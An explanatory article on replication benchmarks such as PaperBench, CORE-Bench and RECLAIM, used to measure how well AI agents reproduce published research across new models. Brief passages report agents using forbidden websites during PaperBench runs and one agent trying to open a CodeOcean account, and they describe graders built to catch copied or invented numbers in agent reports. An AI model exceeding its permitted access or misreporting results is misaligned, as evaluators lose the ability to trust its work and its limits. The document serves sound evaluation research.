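# Tracking progress in AI research automation by rerunning replication benchmarks on new models

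## What replication benchmarks are and why the same one is run on each new model

A replication benchmark is a fixed set of published research results that an AI agent must reproduce, and a rule for scoring each attempt. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how much of the practical work of research an AI system can do without help. This work consists of reading a paper, installing software, writing and repairing code, running the experiments and comparing the results with the published ones. Many of the papers come from machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer, but some benchmarks also include papers from medicine and the social sciences.

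Evaluators can run the same benchmark on each new model and track how scores change over time. Rising scores suggest that AI is acquiring the skills of a research engineer, and the rate of increase gives some idea of how fast. Machine learning is a special case because the engineers whose work the benchmark imitates also build the next model.

### One task from start to finish

A typical task in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, concerns SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that handles both images and text to a new job. Its inventors claim that it needs only forward passes through the network, without the backward pass used in ordinary training. In one of the configurations in their paper that use less compute, the adapted model classifies satellite images from the EuroSAT collection with 79.42% accuracy. The agent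 must match that accuracy, within a stated tolerance, in an experiment it runs itself.

The agent receives the text of the paper, any supplement, links to any released code and data, and a limited number of hours on a GPU, the kind of processor used for machine learning. It is told which result to aim for but has to find the exact configuration in the paper. Without further help, it installs the software, resolves version conflicts, decides how to use its GPU hours, and debugs whatever fails. It then writes a report on what it ran, what it measured, and whether it concluded that the result held up. The grader treats the report's claims as unverified and traces each number back to the run that produced it, so an agent that merely copies 79.42% from the paper scores zero.

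*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent a paper, a single GPU and 12 hours, and forbade it to look at the original authors' code. The agent had to submit a set of files, including one script that reproduces the paper's results. The evaluators then ran that script on a fresh machine to tell real output from numbers the agent had typed in.

### The terms

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself. A *scaffold* is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop to act in. In the simplest scaffolds, the model proposes an action, such as a command to install a package, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model stops or time runs out. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard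 of agent scores, note that more elaborate scaffolds can add rules for what to drop when the model's input grows too long, planning prompts, written guides to particular jobs, self-criticism steps and calls to other models.

An *agent* is the model and the scaffold together, and a benchmark run tests the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together", where "harness" means the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop.

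*Rerunning* means reproducing a result with the authors' own code and data. *Rebuilding* means writing the code from the paper, either because the authors never released theirs or because the benchmark forbids using it. The terminology varies across the literature. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the post that launched the rerunning benchmark CORE-Bench, calls rerunning "reproducibility" and keeps "replication" for repeating the experiment itself, perhaps with new human subjects. In PaperBench, "replicate" means rebuild. Rerunning is often difficult. The post notes that experts in a 2022 reproducibility challenge failed on more than a third of the papers even though they had the code and data.

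Some benchmarks score an attempt by comparing one number with the published one. Others use a *rubric*, a written list of requirements, often weighted. The rubrics in PaperBench are trees. Each requirement at the tip of a branch earns 1 or 0, and each node above it takes the weighted average of the nodes below:

score of a node = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where the s are the scores of the nodes directly below and the w their weights. Take a small invented rubric in which "the method is in the code" has weight 2, while "the experiment ran" and "the result matches" have weight 1 each. An agent that wrote correct code and ran it, but got the wrong result, scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 75%. So a rubric score of 75% does not mean that the agent reproduced three results in four, and it may have reproduced none.

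Starace and colleagues found that grading against a long rubric takes a human expert tens of hours for a single paper, so they used an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades attempts against the rubric.

### Why replication makes a useful yardstick

The main attraction of replication benchmarks is that evaluators can compare an agent's attempt with a published result. An agent's new ideas are harder to evaluate because reviewers disagree about whether they are any good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes replication benchmarks as a way to turn the vague question of whether an agent did science into something a machine can check.

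They also explain why comparing a result with the published number is a weaker check than it looks. In a software benchmark, a programmer has written tests beforehand that plausible but wrong code will fail. A faulty reimplementation of a paper, however, can land near the published number by luck. An accuracy of 0.91 is also correct only for a particular data split, random seed and definition of the metric. The published number may be hard to recover too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. Benchmark builders therefore need to confirm that a paper's results can be reproduced before using them as answers. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues reproduced 90 papers by hand.

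People have also done the same work, which shows how difficult the tasks are for humans and lets us compare models with them directly. Starace and colleagues recruited machine learning PhD students and graduates to attempt a few of the papers under similar conditions. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024.

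Replication tasks are also useful because they are long. Starace and colleagues estimate that a full replication takes an expert at least several days. An agent can answer an exam question in one step, but over a task this long it has to plan, notice its own mistakes and decide when to give up on an approach. Anyone handing it a research project would want to know how well it does these things. New papers are also always available. A model may have seen older papers and their code in training, but every conference brings a few thousand new ones. RECLAIM is designed to be rebuilt each year from new papers, though each rebuilt version is a different benchmark, and a series of results that spans versions has to account for the change.

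Replication mainly leaves out the choice of question, because someone else has already decided that the problem was worth working on and which experiment would settle it. The agent also knows that there is a positive result to find, unlike a researcher trying a new idea. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust. Replication covers most of the work those researchers have delegated but little of that judgement. It is better seen as a prerequisite for original research than as a sample of it, so persistent failure would be good evidence against automated research, but success would be much weaker evidence for it. Safety thresholds can therefore put only limited weight on replication scores.

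### Why the benchmark has to stay the same

A score on a replication benchmark depends on five things:

score = f(model, scaffold, tasks, budget, grader)

The budget covers whatever the agent may use, such as hours, GPU time and tokens (the units of text for which developers charge). Evaluators run the series to learn about the model, the first of the five. If only the model changes, any change in score comes from the model or from luck. If another of the five also changes, the evaluator has to know how much that change alone affected the score before attributing the rest to the model.

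A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning setting in two scaffolds, on 39 rerunning tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench. It solved 94.9% of them in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes for its own models, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, which came with the benchmark. Scaffolds can also affect scores on tasks other than replication. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, though that is a difference of only four tasks.

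The choice of tasks affects scores by a similar amount. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent in RECLAIM, reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights, and 12% of those whose authors had released no code. Grading also matters. PaperBench has a cheaper version in which the agent only writes the code and the judge grades only the code, without checking that it runs. In the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one. The time limit made the least difference in the PaperBench experiments. Raising it from 12 hours to 36 increased o1's score from 24.4% to 26.0%. But o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and a model that can make good use of more time would presumably lose more under a short limit.

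Suppose a team has a benchmark of 40 papers, and last year's model reproduced 12 of them, or 30%. This year's model reproduces 20, or 50%, with the same scaffold, papers, GPU allowance and grader. Chance affects these scores, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and repeated runs would show by how much. The rest of the 20-point gain comes from the model, because nothing else changed.

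A second team also starts from 30%, but it adopts a new scaffold that restarts crashed jobs at the same time as the new model. The new agent reproduces 24 papers, or 60%. To work out how much of this gain came from the model, the team would need to run the old model in the new scaffold, which it never did. If the old model would have reached 55% there, the new one adds only 5 points and most of the gain comes from the scaffold. If the old model would have stayed at 30%, the scaffold does nothing for it, and the whole gain appears only when the new model uses the scaffold. Even then it would be odd to credit the model alone, since the new scaffold may be one that only a better model can use.

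Both cases have occurred in practice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, cites a series of software engineering results of the first kind, in which scores rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 using the same scaffold throughout. CORE-Bench is closer to the second. At its launch in 2024, the best agent, GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, scored 22% on the hardest level. Less than two years later, Nadgir and colleagues recorded 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, also in CORE-Agent. Between the two results, the researchers had corrected or removed faulty tasks and added ten new ones. CORE-Agent, which began as a modification of a scaffold called AutoGPT, had also moved to a different code library while keeping its name. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but these two scores are not enough to determine how much.

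### The trouble with a scaffold that never changes

The obvious remedy is to freeze everything, but a frozen scaffold can favor some models over others because its design relies on guesses about what a model needs help with. Starace and colleagues found that most of their agents stopped work early, so they wrote a second scaffold that removed the option of stopping and told the model to take one step at a time. With it, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had led in the first scaffold, fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on which scaffold an evaluator freezes.

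Over several years the mismatch can grow. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but warns that its design choices interact with each model's properties, and cites engineering experience that a scaffold's assumptions go out of date faster than models improve. GPT-5.4's score of 51.3% in CORE-Agent shows how this can distort a series of results. Someone who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would conclude that GPT-5.4 was far worse at rerunning papers than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1%, and would not know about the 94.9%.

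It is less clear how often a fixed scaffold misleads this badly. The evaluation organisation METR tests most models in its own general-purpose scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical essay, objects that METR therefore misses gains that came from products such as Claude Code and Codex. When METR checked, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it found no statistically significant advantage for either product with the two models it tried. This is some reassurance, but only for those two models, and the tasks were not replications.

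Updating the scaffold brings back the second team's problem, because the newest score then reflects both a new model and a new scaffold. Comparing it with earlier scores requires rerunning the older models in the new scaffold, which is possible only while their developers still offer them.

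## Choosing a benchmark

An evaluator has to use the same benchmark throughout a series of reruns, and the benchmark determines what a rise in score means. A ten-point gain on PaperBench can come entirely from code that never ran. On CORE-Bench, it means the agent got the released code of four or five more papers working. On RECLAIM, it means the agent recovered the central result of ten more papers. Comparing these gains requires knowing each benchmark's tasks and scoring rules.

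### Rebuilding a paper from scratch: PaperBench

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI chose 20 papers from those selected for a talk or a "spotlight" at ICML 2024, a large machine learning conference. GPT-4o did the first round of filtering, and the researchers then read a random selection of the remaining papers. A paper needed at least one substantial experiment and enough detail for someone to repeat it from the text. The researchers dropped papers that required training across several machines, new data from human participants, or closed models such as GPT-4. They also needed an author of each paper to help with the grading criteria, and approached 42 authors to find 20 who agreed. The final 20 papers cover 12 topics, from reinforcement learning to probabilistic methods.

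The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which its authors clear up ambiguities and say which parts are out of scope. It may browse the internet except for forbidden sites, which include the authors' own code and any other replication online. In 10 of 646 runs the agent used a forbidden site, and the researchers set those scores to zero. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter.

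Two research engineers drafted each rubric and then checked it with an author of the paper, a process that took several weeks per paper. Each rubric starts with the statement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, splits this into the separate contributions, and keeps splitting until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 final requirements, which the judge grades one by one. They come in three types, with totals over the 20 papers given below.

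| Type of item | What earns the point | What the judge reads | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The source code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Documentation, source code and the reproduction script | 3,674 |
| Execution | Running the script carried out a particular step | The same files and the log of the run | 4,076 |
| Result Match | The run produced evidence of a particular result in the paper | Documentation, script, log and output files, but no source code | 566 |

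One of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update. A Code Development item in its rubric requires code that generates a specific model's predictions on a specific dataset and scores them. An Execution item requires the script to have evaluated a simplified version of the forecasting method in every configuration and recorded the scores. The matching Result Match item requires those scores to show that the simplification makes the forecasts worse. So "matching a result" can mean reproducing the direction of an effect without having to reproduce a particular number.

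An agent that matches every result has replicated the paper, but Starace and colleagues wanted the score to rise gradually as agents improve. A rubric with only Result Match items would give no credit for correct code that crashed, so the rubric also has items for code. It covers what happened when the code ran as well, because in practice nobody can reliably tell whether a large program is right just by reading it.

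The weights in a rubric express how important a requirement is relative to its siblings, whatever its difficulty. Suppose a node has three children. The child with weight 3 scores 1, the child with weight 2 scores 0.5, and the child with weight 1 scores 0. The parent's score is then

(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67.

The score of 0.5 must itself be an average, perhaps of two equally weighted items, one of which the agent satisfied. The parent's score of 0.67 then counts toward the average one level up, and so on to the top of the tree.

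One can also read the tree downwards, to see how much a single item is worth. At each level, divide the node's weight by the total weight of the node and its siblings, then multiply these fractions along the path:

share of an item = (w₁/W₁) × (w₂/W₂) × … × (wₖ/Wₖ)

At each level, w is the weight of the node on the path and W is the total weight of its group. In the example, each of the two items under the child with weight 2 counts for 1/2 × 2/6, or one sixth, of the parent. If the parent carries a quarter of the whole rubric, satisfying one of these items adds 1/24, or about four points, to the agent's score for the paper.

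The number of items of a given type is therefore a poor guide to how much that type counts, and the number of items in a paper's rubric is a poor guide to how much the paper counts. The rubric for a paper on physics-informed neural networks has 1,963 items, almost a quarter of the benchmark, while the shortest rubric has 69. The final score is a plain average over the 20 papers, so each of these two contributes one twentieth, and an average item in the short rubric is worth about 28 times as much as one in the long rubric. Starace and colleagues argue that counting papers understates the size of the benchmark because each paper tests hundreds of requirements. This seems only partly right, since the items in a paper are far from independent. If one library fails to install, an agent can fail all of a paper's Execution and Result Match items.

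A model can earn a replication score without matching any of the original results. When o1 averaged 24.4%, it earned 43.3% of the available credit for code, 4.5% for execution, and none for matching results.

### What the human baseline on PaperBench measured

For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues selected eight machine learning PhD students and graduates by CV and a technical test. The researchers chose four papers, arranged three independent attempts at each, and assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants had the same materials as the agents and nearly the same instructions. Most attempts used the same type of GPU as the agents, but four used a faster one. Participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot but, like the agents, could not use the authors' code.

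The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the researchers graded all the attempts and let only the best of the three for each paper continue. Participants' timesheets included the hours when an experiment ran unattended overnight, so that human and agent hours would be roughly comparable. The attempt on one paper ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour figure of 41.4% is based on the other three papers.

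The researchers also let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its files at several points. It was ahead of the human experts in the first hours, when they were presumably still reading, and they overtook it only after 24 hours. With two days of work, the experts also mostly wrote correct code but matched few of the published results. Their best attempts on the three papers earned 72.4% of the credit for code, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for matching results.

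This makes the baseline useful as a rough marker, but a weak basis for claiming that a model has passed human level. The comparison favours the humans, because it sets the best of three attempts by people who were confident about their paper against an average over o1's runs. A typical PhD student would presumably score lower. The participants could also use AI assistants from around the start of 2025, so the baseline does not quite measure unaided human performance. No human attempted the other 16 papers, so a model that averages 45% over the whole benchmark has not necessarily beaten the human score of 41.4%. The evaluator would need to check the model's average on the same three papers.

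### Rerunning released code: CORE-Bench

Builders of replication benchmarks want tasks that are hard for an agent but much easier for the builder to prepare and verify. Checking whether one paper's code still works can take hours, and Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to do this for about a hundred papers from several fields. *CORE-Bench* therefore uses CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" containing their code, their data and a description of the software needed to run them. Visitors to the site can rerun a capsule with one click, so the builder can easily get the right answers, while the agent has to get the code working with parts of the capsule missing.

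Siegel and colleagues selected 90 of 5,090 capsules, of which 37 come from computer science, 28 from the social sciences and 25 from medicine. Each belongs to a publicly accessible paper and includes a README and code in Python or R. The code must start with a fairly simple command, finish within 45 minutes, and give clearly labelled results that vary little from run to run. The capsule must be smaller than 10 GB, and the researchers must have run it successfully on their own machine. They acknowledge that many real papers would fail these criteria. The criteria make every task solvable, but they also remove much of what makes reproducing a stranger's work unpleasant, such as unlabelled outputs and code that takes a week to run.

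Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, with the same questions at each level:

- On Easy, the agent receives the complete output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- On Medium, it receives the code with instructions and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe from which a computer builds the right software environment automatically. The agent has to run the given command and then find the answers.
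- On Hard, it receives the code, the data and the README. The output, the Dockerfile and the authors' script for starting the run are all missing. The task description says in plain English what to run, and the agent has to work out which libraries the code needs, install versions that work together, find the right command, and then look for the answers.

When CORE-Bench launched, GPT-4o in CORE-Agent solved 60% of the tasks on Easy, where the agent is given the code's output, and 58% on Medium, where it is given working instructions for running the code. It solved just over a fifth on Hard, where it has to build the environment itself, and it often got stuck trying to install the same library repeatedly. Most later work on CORE-Bench uses Hard, which is also the closest level to what a researcher faces after downloading someone's code.

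The questions are about particular outputs, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after its tenth round of training or the correlation between two variables in a named plot of air quality in a kitchen. In roughly half of the papers, all the questions are about figures, so the agent must also be able to read images. Each paper has between one and eight questions, and the agent solves the task only if it answers all of them correctly. It can therefore rerun the code perfectly and still score zero for the paper by misreading one axis label. At least one question per task has an answer that would be very hard to guess.

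Some programs give slightly different results each time, because they start from random numbers. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran every capsule three times and accept an answer if it lies within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which they would expect the result of another run to fall. The standard formula for such an interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of runs. With three runs t is 4.30, and the interval extends almost five standard deviations to either side. If the three runs gave accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, the benchmark would accept anything from about 76% to 86%. This is generous, but it matters little here, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary at all. For the rest the interval shrinks to a single value.

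Siegel and colleagues compare an agent's answers with the output of the paper's code. They did not set out to check whether the paper reports that output correctly, so an agent can pass even if the published table contains a mistake. For the same reason, they saw no need to include papers whose code does not work. They set aside half of the papers for developing agents and report scores on the other 45, so each task in a single run is worth 2.2 percentage points.

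### Working from whatever the authors released: RECLAIM

PaperBench takes the authors' code away from the agent even where it exists, and CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code works. Neither gives much idea of how an agent would do on papers as it finds them, some with everything attached and others with nothing. Salunkhe and colleagues, whose benchmark dates from September 2026, made this difference the thing to measure. They sorted papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine learning conference, into three tiers:

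- *Run*: the authors released code, data and trained weights. The agent has to get them working and carry out the experiment.
- *Retrain*: the authors released code and data but no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
- *Reimplement*: the authors released no code. The agent writes the method from the paper, using datasets that are public.

The benchmark began with a random sample of 1,000 conference papers. A language model with access to GitHub and similar sites read each paper and searched for its released files, and it could fully verify 687 papers. The researchers then drew a pool of 200 and checked the evidence for each by hand. The final benchmark has 34 Run papers, 33 Retrain papers and 33 Reimplement papers. The split among the verified conference papers was much less even, with 33% in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The remaining 10% had no experiments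 or depended on unavailable files.

Making the tiers equal in size makes their scores equally precise, but it affects the overall figure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of the 100 papers, and weighting its rate in each of the three tiers by that tier's share of NeurIPS papers gives about 30%. Even the weighted figure is not a good estimate for NeurIPS as a whole, because the researchers capped the computing time a paper could need and often preferred the eligible papers that needed the least computing.

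For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one result in advance, which they call the match target. It comes from the cheapest experiment in the paper that still establishes the central claim. The most prominent results tend to come from a paper's largest model, but the paper often includes a smaller version of the same experiment that costs less to run. The target specifies the setting, the metric, the published value and what counts as a match. Depending on the claim, a match can mean coming close to a number, passing a threshold or finding an effect in the right direction.

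The target for SharpZO is 79.42%, the score of a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted using 16 labelled examples of each class in EuroSAT. The paper is in the Run tier because its code, the images and the CLIP weights are public.

Salunkhe and colleagues give each paper 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours of GPU time, depending on how much they estimate the target needs. An H100 is a processor widely used for training AI models. They could take the estimate directly from the paper in only 20 cases and worked out the rest from the experimental details. The SharpZO target should need 0.07 H100-hours, or about four minutes, and gets 8 hours, so an agent that fails on it is unlikely to have failed for lack of GPU time.

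A language model audits each run and scores it from 0 to 10. It reads the logs and saved outputs and may recalculate a metric from them, but it never reruns the agent's experiment. In PaperBench, by contrast, evaluators rerun the agent's script before the judge starts grading. For SharpZO, the scale would work roughly as follows. An agent that runs the right experiment and gets an accuracy within tolerance scores 10 if it fixed the random seed or averaged several runs, and 9 if it relied on a single unseeded run. Small departures from the protocol that leave the measurement intact lower the score to 8. If SharpZO's pipeline ran properly but the accuracy fell just outside the tolerance, the score is 7, and a clear miss in an otherwise sound run scores 6. Runs with more serious problems score between 1 and 5. A run that reports a copied or invented number scores 0, regardless of the quality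 of the other work.

A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. Since there are 100 papers, each percentage point in the reproduction rate is one paper. A second measure, the mean audit score, also reflects progress on papers that an agent failed to reproduce. The two measures can show different gaps between agents. In the Retrain tier, Muse Spark 1.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the same number of papers, and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced a little over half as many. Yet the two stronger agents scored at least 6 on more than twice as many papers as MiniMax-M2.7. Reporting only full reproductions would miss much of that difference.

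RECLAIM also takes the least work of the three to renew. A language model does the first reading of each year's papers, and people check only the shortlist. PaperBench would need new rubrics, and each existing one took experts many tens of hours. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard.

### Other benchmarks, by what the agent starts with

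Many benchmarks fall between these designs, and what the agent is given at the start is a good guide to what they test. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, AutoExperiment gives the agent a paper's working code with up to five functions removed. Removing more functions gradually shifts the task from rerunning code towards rebuilding it. This is an attractive way to control difficulty, but the benchmark draws on only four papers.

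EXP-Bench gives the agent a research question, a general description of the method and some starter code, but not the paper. The agent has to design the experiment as well as run it. Scientist-Bench is further still from replication. It gives the agent the datasets, a description of the method to build and 15 to 20 of the works that the original paper cites, then uses a language model to compare the agent's work with the human paper. These tasks are closer to original research, which makes their grading less certain.

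In the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, the agent has to reproduce successive improvements to NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. The benchmark is narrow, but the work closely resembles what engineers do to make training faster. Other sciences also have replication benchmarks, including PRBench for physics and ReplicationBench for astrophysics. MLE-bench, which uses data science competitions, often appears beside these in model comparisons, but it is not a replication benchmark because the agent may use any method that scores well.

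### Weighing the alternatives

The first criterion is *room above current scores*, since a saturated benchmark cannot show further progress. CORE-Bench Hard has little room left for the strongest agents, now that one has solved every task in a corrected version, but it still works for small or older models. The room left on PaperBench and RECLAIM is harder to judge. The published PaperBench scores in the twenties come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would score. The best overall rate on RECLAIM is 27%, but Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Before committing to either benchmark, an evaluator should try the strongest available agent on a few papers.

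The room left for improvement on a benchmark is the gap between current scores and the highest achievable score, which may be well below 100%. On CORE-Bench the highest achievable score should be close to 100%, because people reproduced every capsule first. On PaperBench it is unclear. The best human attempts fell far short of full marks, and the original authors' code would too, because it is often incomplete or faulty. On RECLAIM nobody has reproduced the papers on the researchers' own machines. In 76 of its 400 runs, the agent carried out a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. It is impossible to say how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because some may come from random variation or different hardware, and some papers may be wrong.

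The benchmark should also be easy enough for some older models to score above zero, because otherwise the series can't measure early progress. Partial credit helps with this, and so do CORE-Bench's easier levels.

*Cost per run* varies by a factor of about 70 across the three benchmarks. GPT-4o cost about $3 per task on CORE-Bench Hard, or about $130 for the 45 test papers. RECLAIM cost $12.21 per attempt on average, or about $1,200 for all 100 papers. Most of that was for GPU time, and it excludes auditing. On PaperBench, o1 cost about $400 per paper and the judge another $66, or roughly $9,300 for one pass. These figures mix models and prices from different years, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

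One pass through a benchmark is rarely enough. In three runs on the same PaperBench paper, in the same scaffold, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8%. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend several runs, and three passes would cost about $28,000. The budget for a series must also cover rerunning older models whenever the scaffold changes. The code-only version of PaperBench would cost less than half as much, but its scores are only weakly related to the full ones, with a correlation of 0.48 for o1. It can be used for a first look at a new model, but it should not replace the full benchmark in a series.

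*Objective grading* is easiest on CORE-Bench, where a program compares answers with stored values, so the same answers always get the same score. RECLAIM has a fixed target, but a language model judges whether the run behind the number was sound. PaperBench relies on a language model for thousands of judgements. Its rubric weights are also a matter of opinion, and Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid. The judges in both benchmarks often, but not always, agree with human graders. But a program that checks only the final answer can't assess how the agent got it, so some loss of objectivity is probably worth accepting for a grader that examines the work.

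*Exposure to contamination* is a greater problem for a series than for a single score. Newer models have had more opportunity to see a paper's code in training, so the effect tends to grow with each release and can look like progress. The code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online. The list of forbidden sites stops an agent from opening that code during a run, but not from using what the model learned of it in training. Starace and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect the models they tested but expected it to become a concern for later ones. The CORE-Bench capsules are also public. In one early run, the agent tried to open an account on CodeOcean to look for missing software requirements, and the researchers have since blocked the site.

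RECLAIM's papers are newer, but all four agents in its first evaluation are newer still. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that remembering the original authors' setup often does not help an agent, because the machines used for the benchmark need different software. They also concede that a remembered fix would count as a success. The Reimplement tier is the safest part of the three benchmarks because there is no official code to remember.

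*Closeness to the work of interest* depends on what the series is for. CORE-Bench best suits a journal that wants to know whether agents can check submissions, because it tests rerunning code in several fields. PaperBench or the Reimplement tier suits someone who wants to know whether AI can turn a written idea into a working experiment. Engineers at an AI company usually start with a large body of working code and change part of it, which is more like the Retrain tier or AutoExperiment. None of the three main benchmarks comes close to the scale of that work. CORE-Bench stops at 45 minutes of running time, PaperBench at one machine, and RECLAIM at 96 H100-hours, while training a leading model takes thousands of processors for weeks. A high score therefore doesn't show how an agent would handle experiments that are too expensive to repeat after a mistake.

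RECLAIM currently looks like the best default for a new series on machine learning research. It has recent papers, a result fixed in advance, a manageable cost and separate scores for rerunning and rebuilding. Its main drawbacks are the lack of a human baseline and the lack of a history. An evaluator can fill in some of that history by running a few older models now, and could add PaperBench's three human-tested papers as a small side test if a comparison with people matters.

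## Fixing the tasks, the budget and the grader

Choosing a benchmark leaves many settings open. PaperBench's rules, for example, put no limit on running time or computing power, and Starace and colleagues only encourage evaluators to report what they used. Two teams can therefore follow the rules exactly and still get scores that aren't comparable. Evaluators should write down a protocol for the tasks, the budget and the grader before the first run. Otherwise, they can always find a good reason to extend a time limit or drop a paper, and they will look harder for one when a new model does worse than they expected.

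### Which tasks the score covers

At least three measures are called PaperBench. The full benchmark has 20 papers. OpenAI also reports scores on a subset of 10 papers that need less than 10 GB of external data. Code-Dev is the cheaper, code-only version.

Almost all of the gap between o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev and its 24.4% on the full benchmark comes from which rubric items count, since its code earned nearly the same credit in both. A team that switched to Code-Dev between two models without saying so could report a 19-point gain even if the second model were no better than the first.

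It is tempting to convert one score into the other. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's scores:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For a Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the formula gives 24.5%. The accuracy of this result is not evidence for the formula, because a fitted line always passes through the averages of its own data. The correlation of 0.48 means the line explains less than a quarter of the variation (0.48² = 0.23). The line was also fitted to results from o1, which could rarely get its code to run. A newer model might write code of the same quality and then debug it until it worked. Its Code-Dev score would be the same as o1's but its full score would be much higher, so the formula would miss the improvement.

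Leaving out papers also changes the score, by different amounts for different agents. The official "lite" version of Code-Dev has five papers. In the full benchmark's results, o1 in IterativeAgent, the scaffold that keeps the model working until time runs out, averages 22.7% on those five papers and 24.4% on all 20. In BasicAgent, which lets the model stop early, o1 averages 8.8% on the five and 13.2% on all 20, so no single correction factor works for both agents.

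Several such choices can affect a single score. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests whether agents replicate papers better when given a knowledge base of techniques and working code from related papers. Without the knowledge base, o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 24.6% in IterativeAgent, compared with the 8.5% Starace and colleagues had reported for the same model in IterativeAgent. The newer experiment used five papers instead of 20, graded only code, gave the agent one hour instead of 12, and took the best of three attempts. Grading only code probably accounts for about half of the difference, since o3-mini earned 16.4% of the credit for code in the original runs. The other eight points could come from any of the remaining changes or from chance.

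The researchers set the one-hour limit to save money, because o1 had improved little after the first hour, but newer models might keep improving for longer. The limit did not apply to PaperCoder, the third scaffold in the experiment, so its higher score of 42.3% with o3-mini may be partly due to extra time.

The comparison the experiment was designed for still holds, because the runs with and without the knowledge base used the same settings. The knowledge base raised o3-mini's score in IterativeAgent from 24.6% to 31.9%. But neither score belongs in a series of results on the full benchmark.

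### What the agent may spend

A time limit needs a rule about what counts as time. Starace and colleagues did not count time that agents spent retrying failed calls to the model's servers. If they had, heavy load on those servers could have lowered a model's score. Even with this rule, a model on faster servers can take more steps before the limit.

GPU hours raise a similar problem. RECLAIM doesn't count time spent waiting for a GPU, but once the agent has one, it counts every hour, even when the GPU sits idle while the model generates its next step. A slow model therefore uses more of its GPU budget on the same experiment. This has mattered little so far, because the four agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available to them, but it would matter for an agent that came close to its limit.

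The type of machine can also affect the score. RECLAIM ran on computers with Arm processors, for which some Python packages have no prebuilt version. Salunkhe and colleagues trace five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight software installation failures in the Run tier to these missing versions. The model might have got further on a more common type of machine, so an evaluator who moves to a new cluster between models should rerun an older model on the new cluster.

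Token use is easy to overlook when time and GPU hours are already limited. RECLAIM allowed every agent 300 rounds of actions per paper but set no limit on total tokens. Muse Spark 1.2 read about 15 million tokens per paper and Qwen3.6-27B about 5 million, so part of Muse Spark's lead may come from using more tokens. An equal token limit would still not make the comparison perfectly fair, because models split text into tokens differently and token prices vary. Recording both tokens and cost at least lets readers see what each model used to reach its score.

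Reasoning effort has no common scale. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran at "max" and Muse Spark at "xhigh", while the other two models ran at their defaults. The same label may not mean the same amount of thinking at two companies, or even in two generations of one company's models. Always using the highest available setting is reasonable if the series is meant to show the best that models can do. Fixing the cost per paper is better for measuring what they can do for a given sum of money. Leaving the setting at its default is the worst choice, because the developer can then change how much the model thinks without the evaluator noticing.

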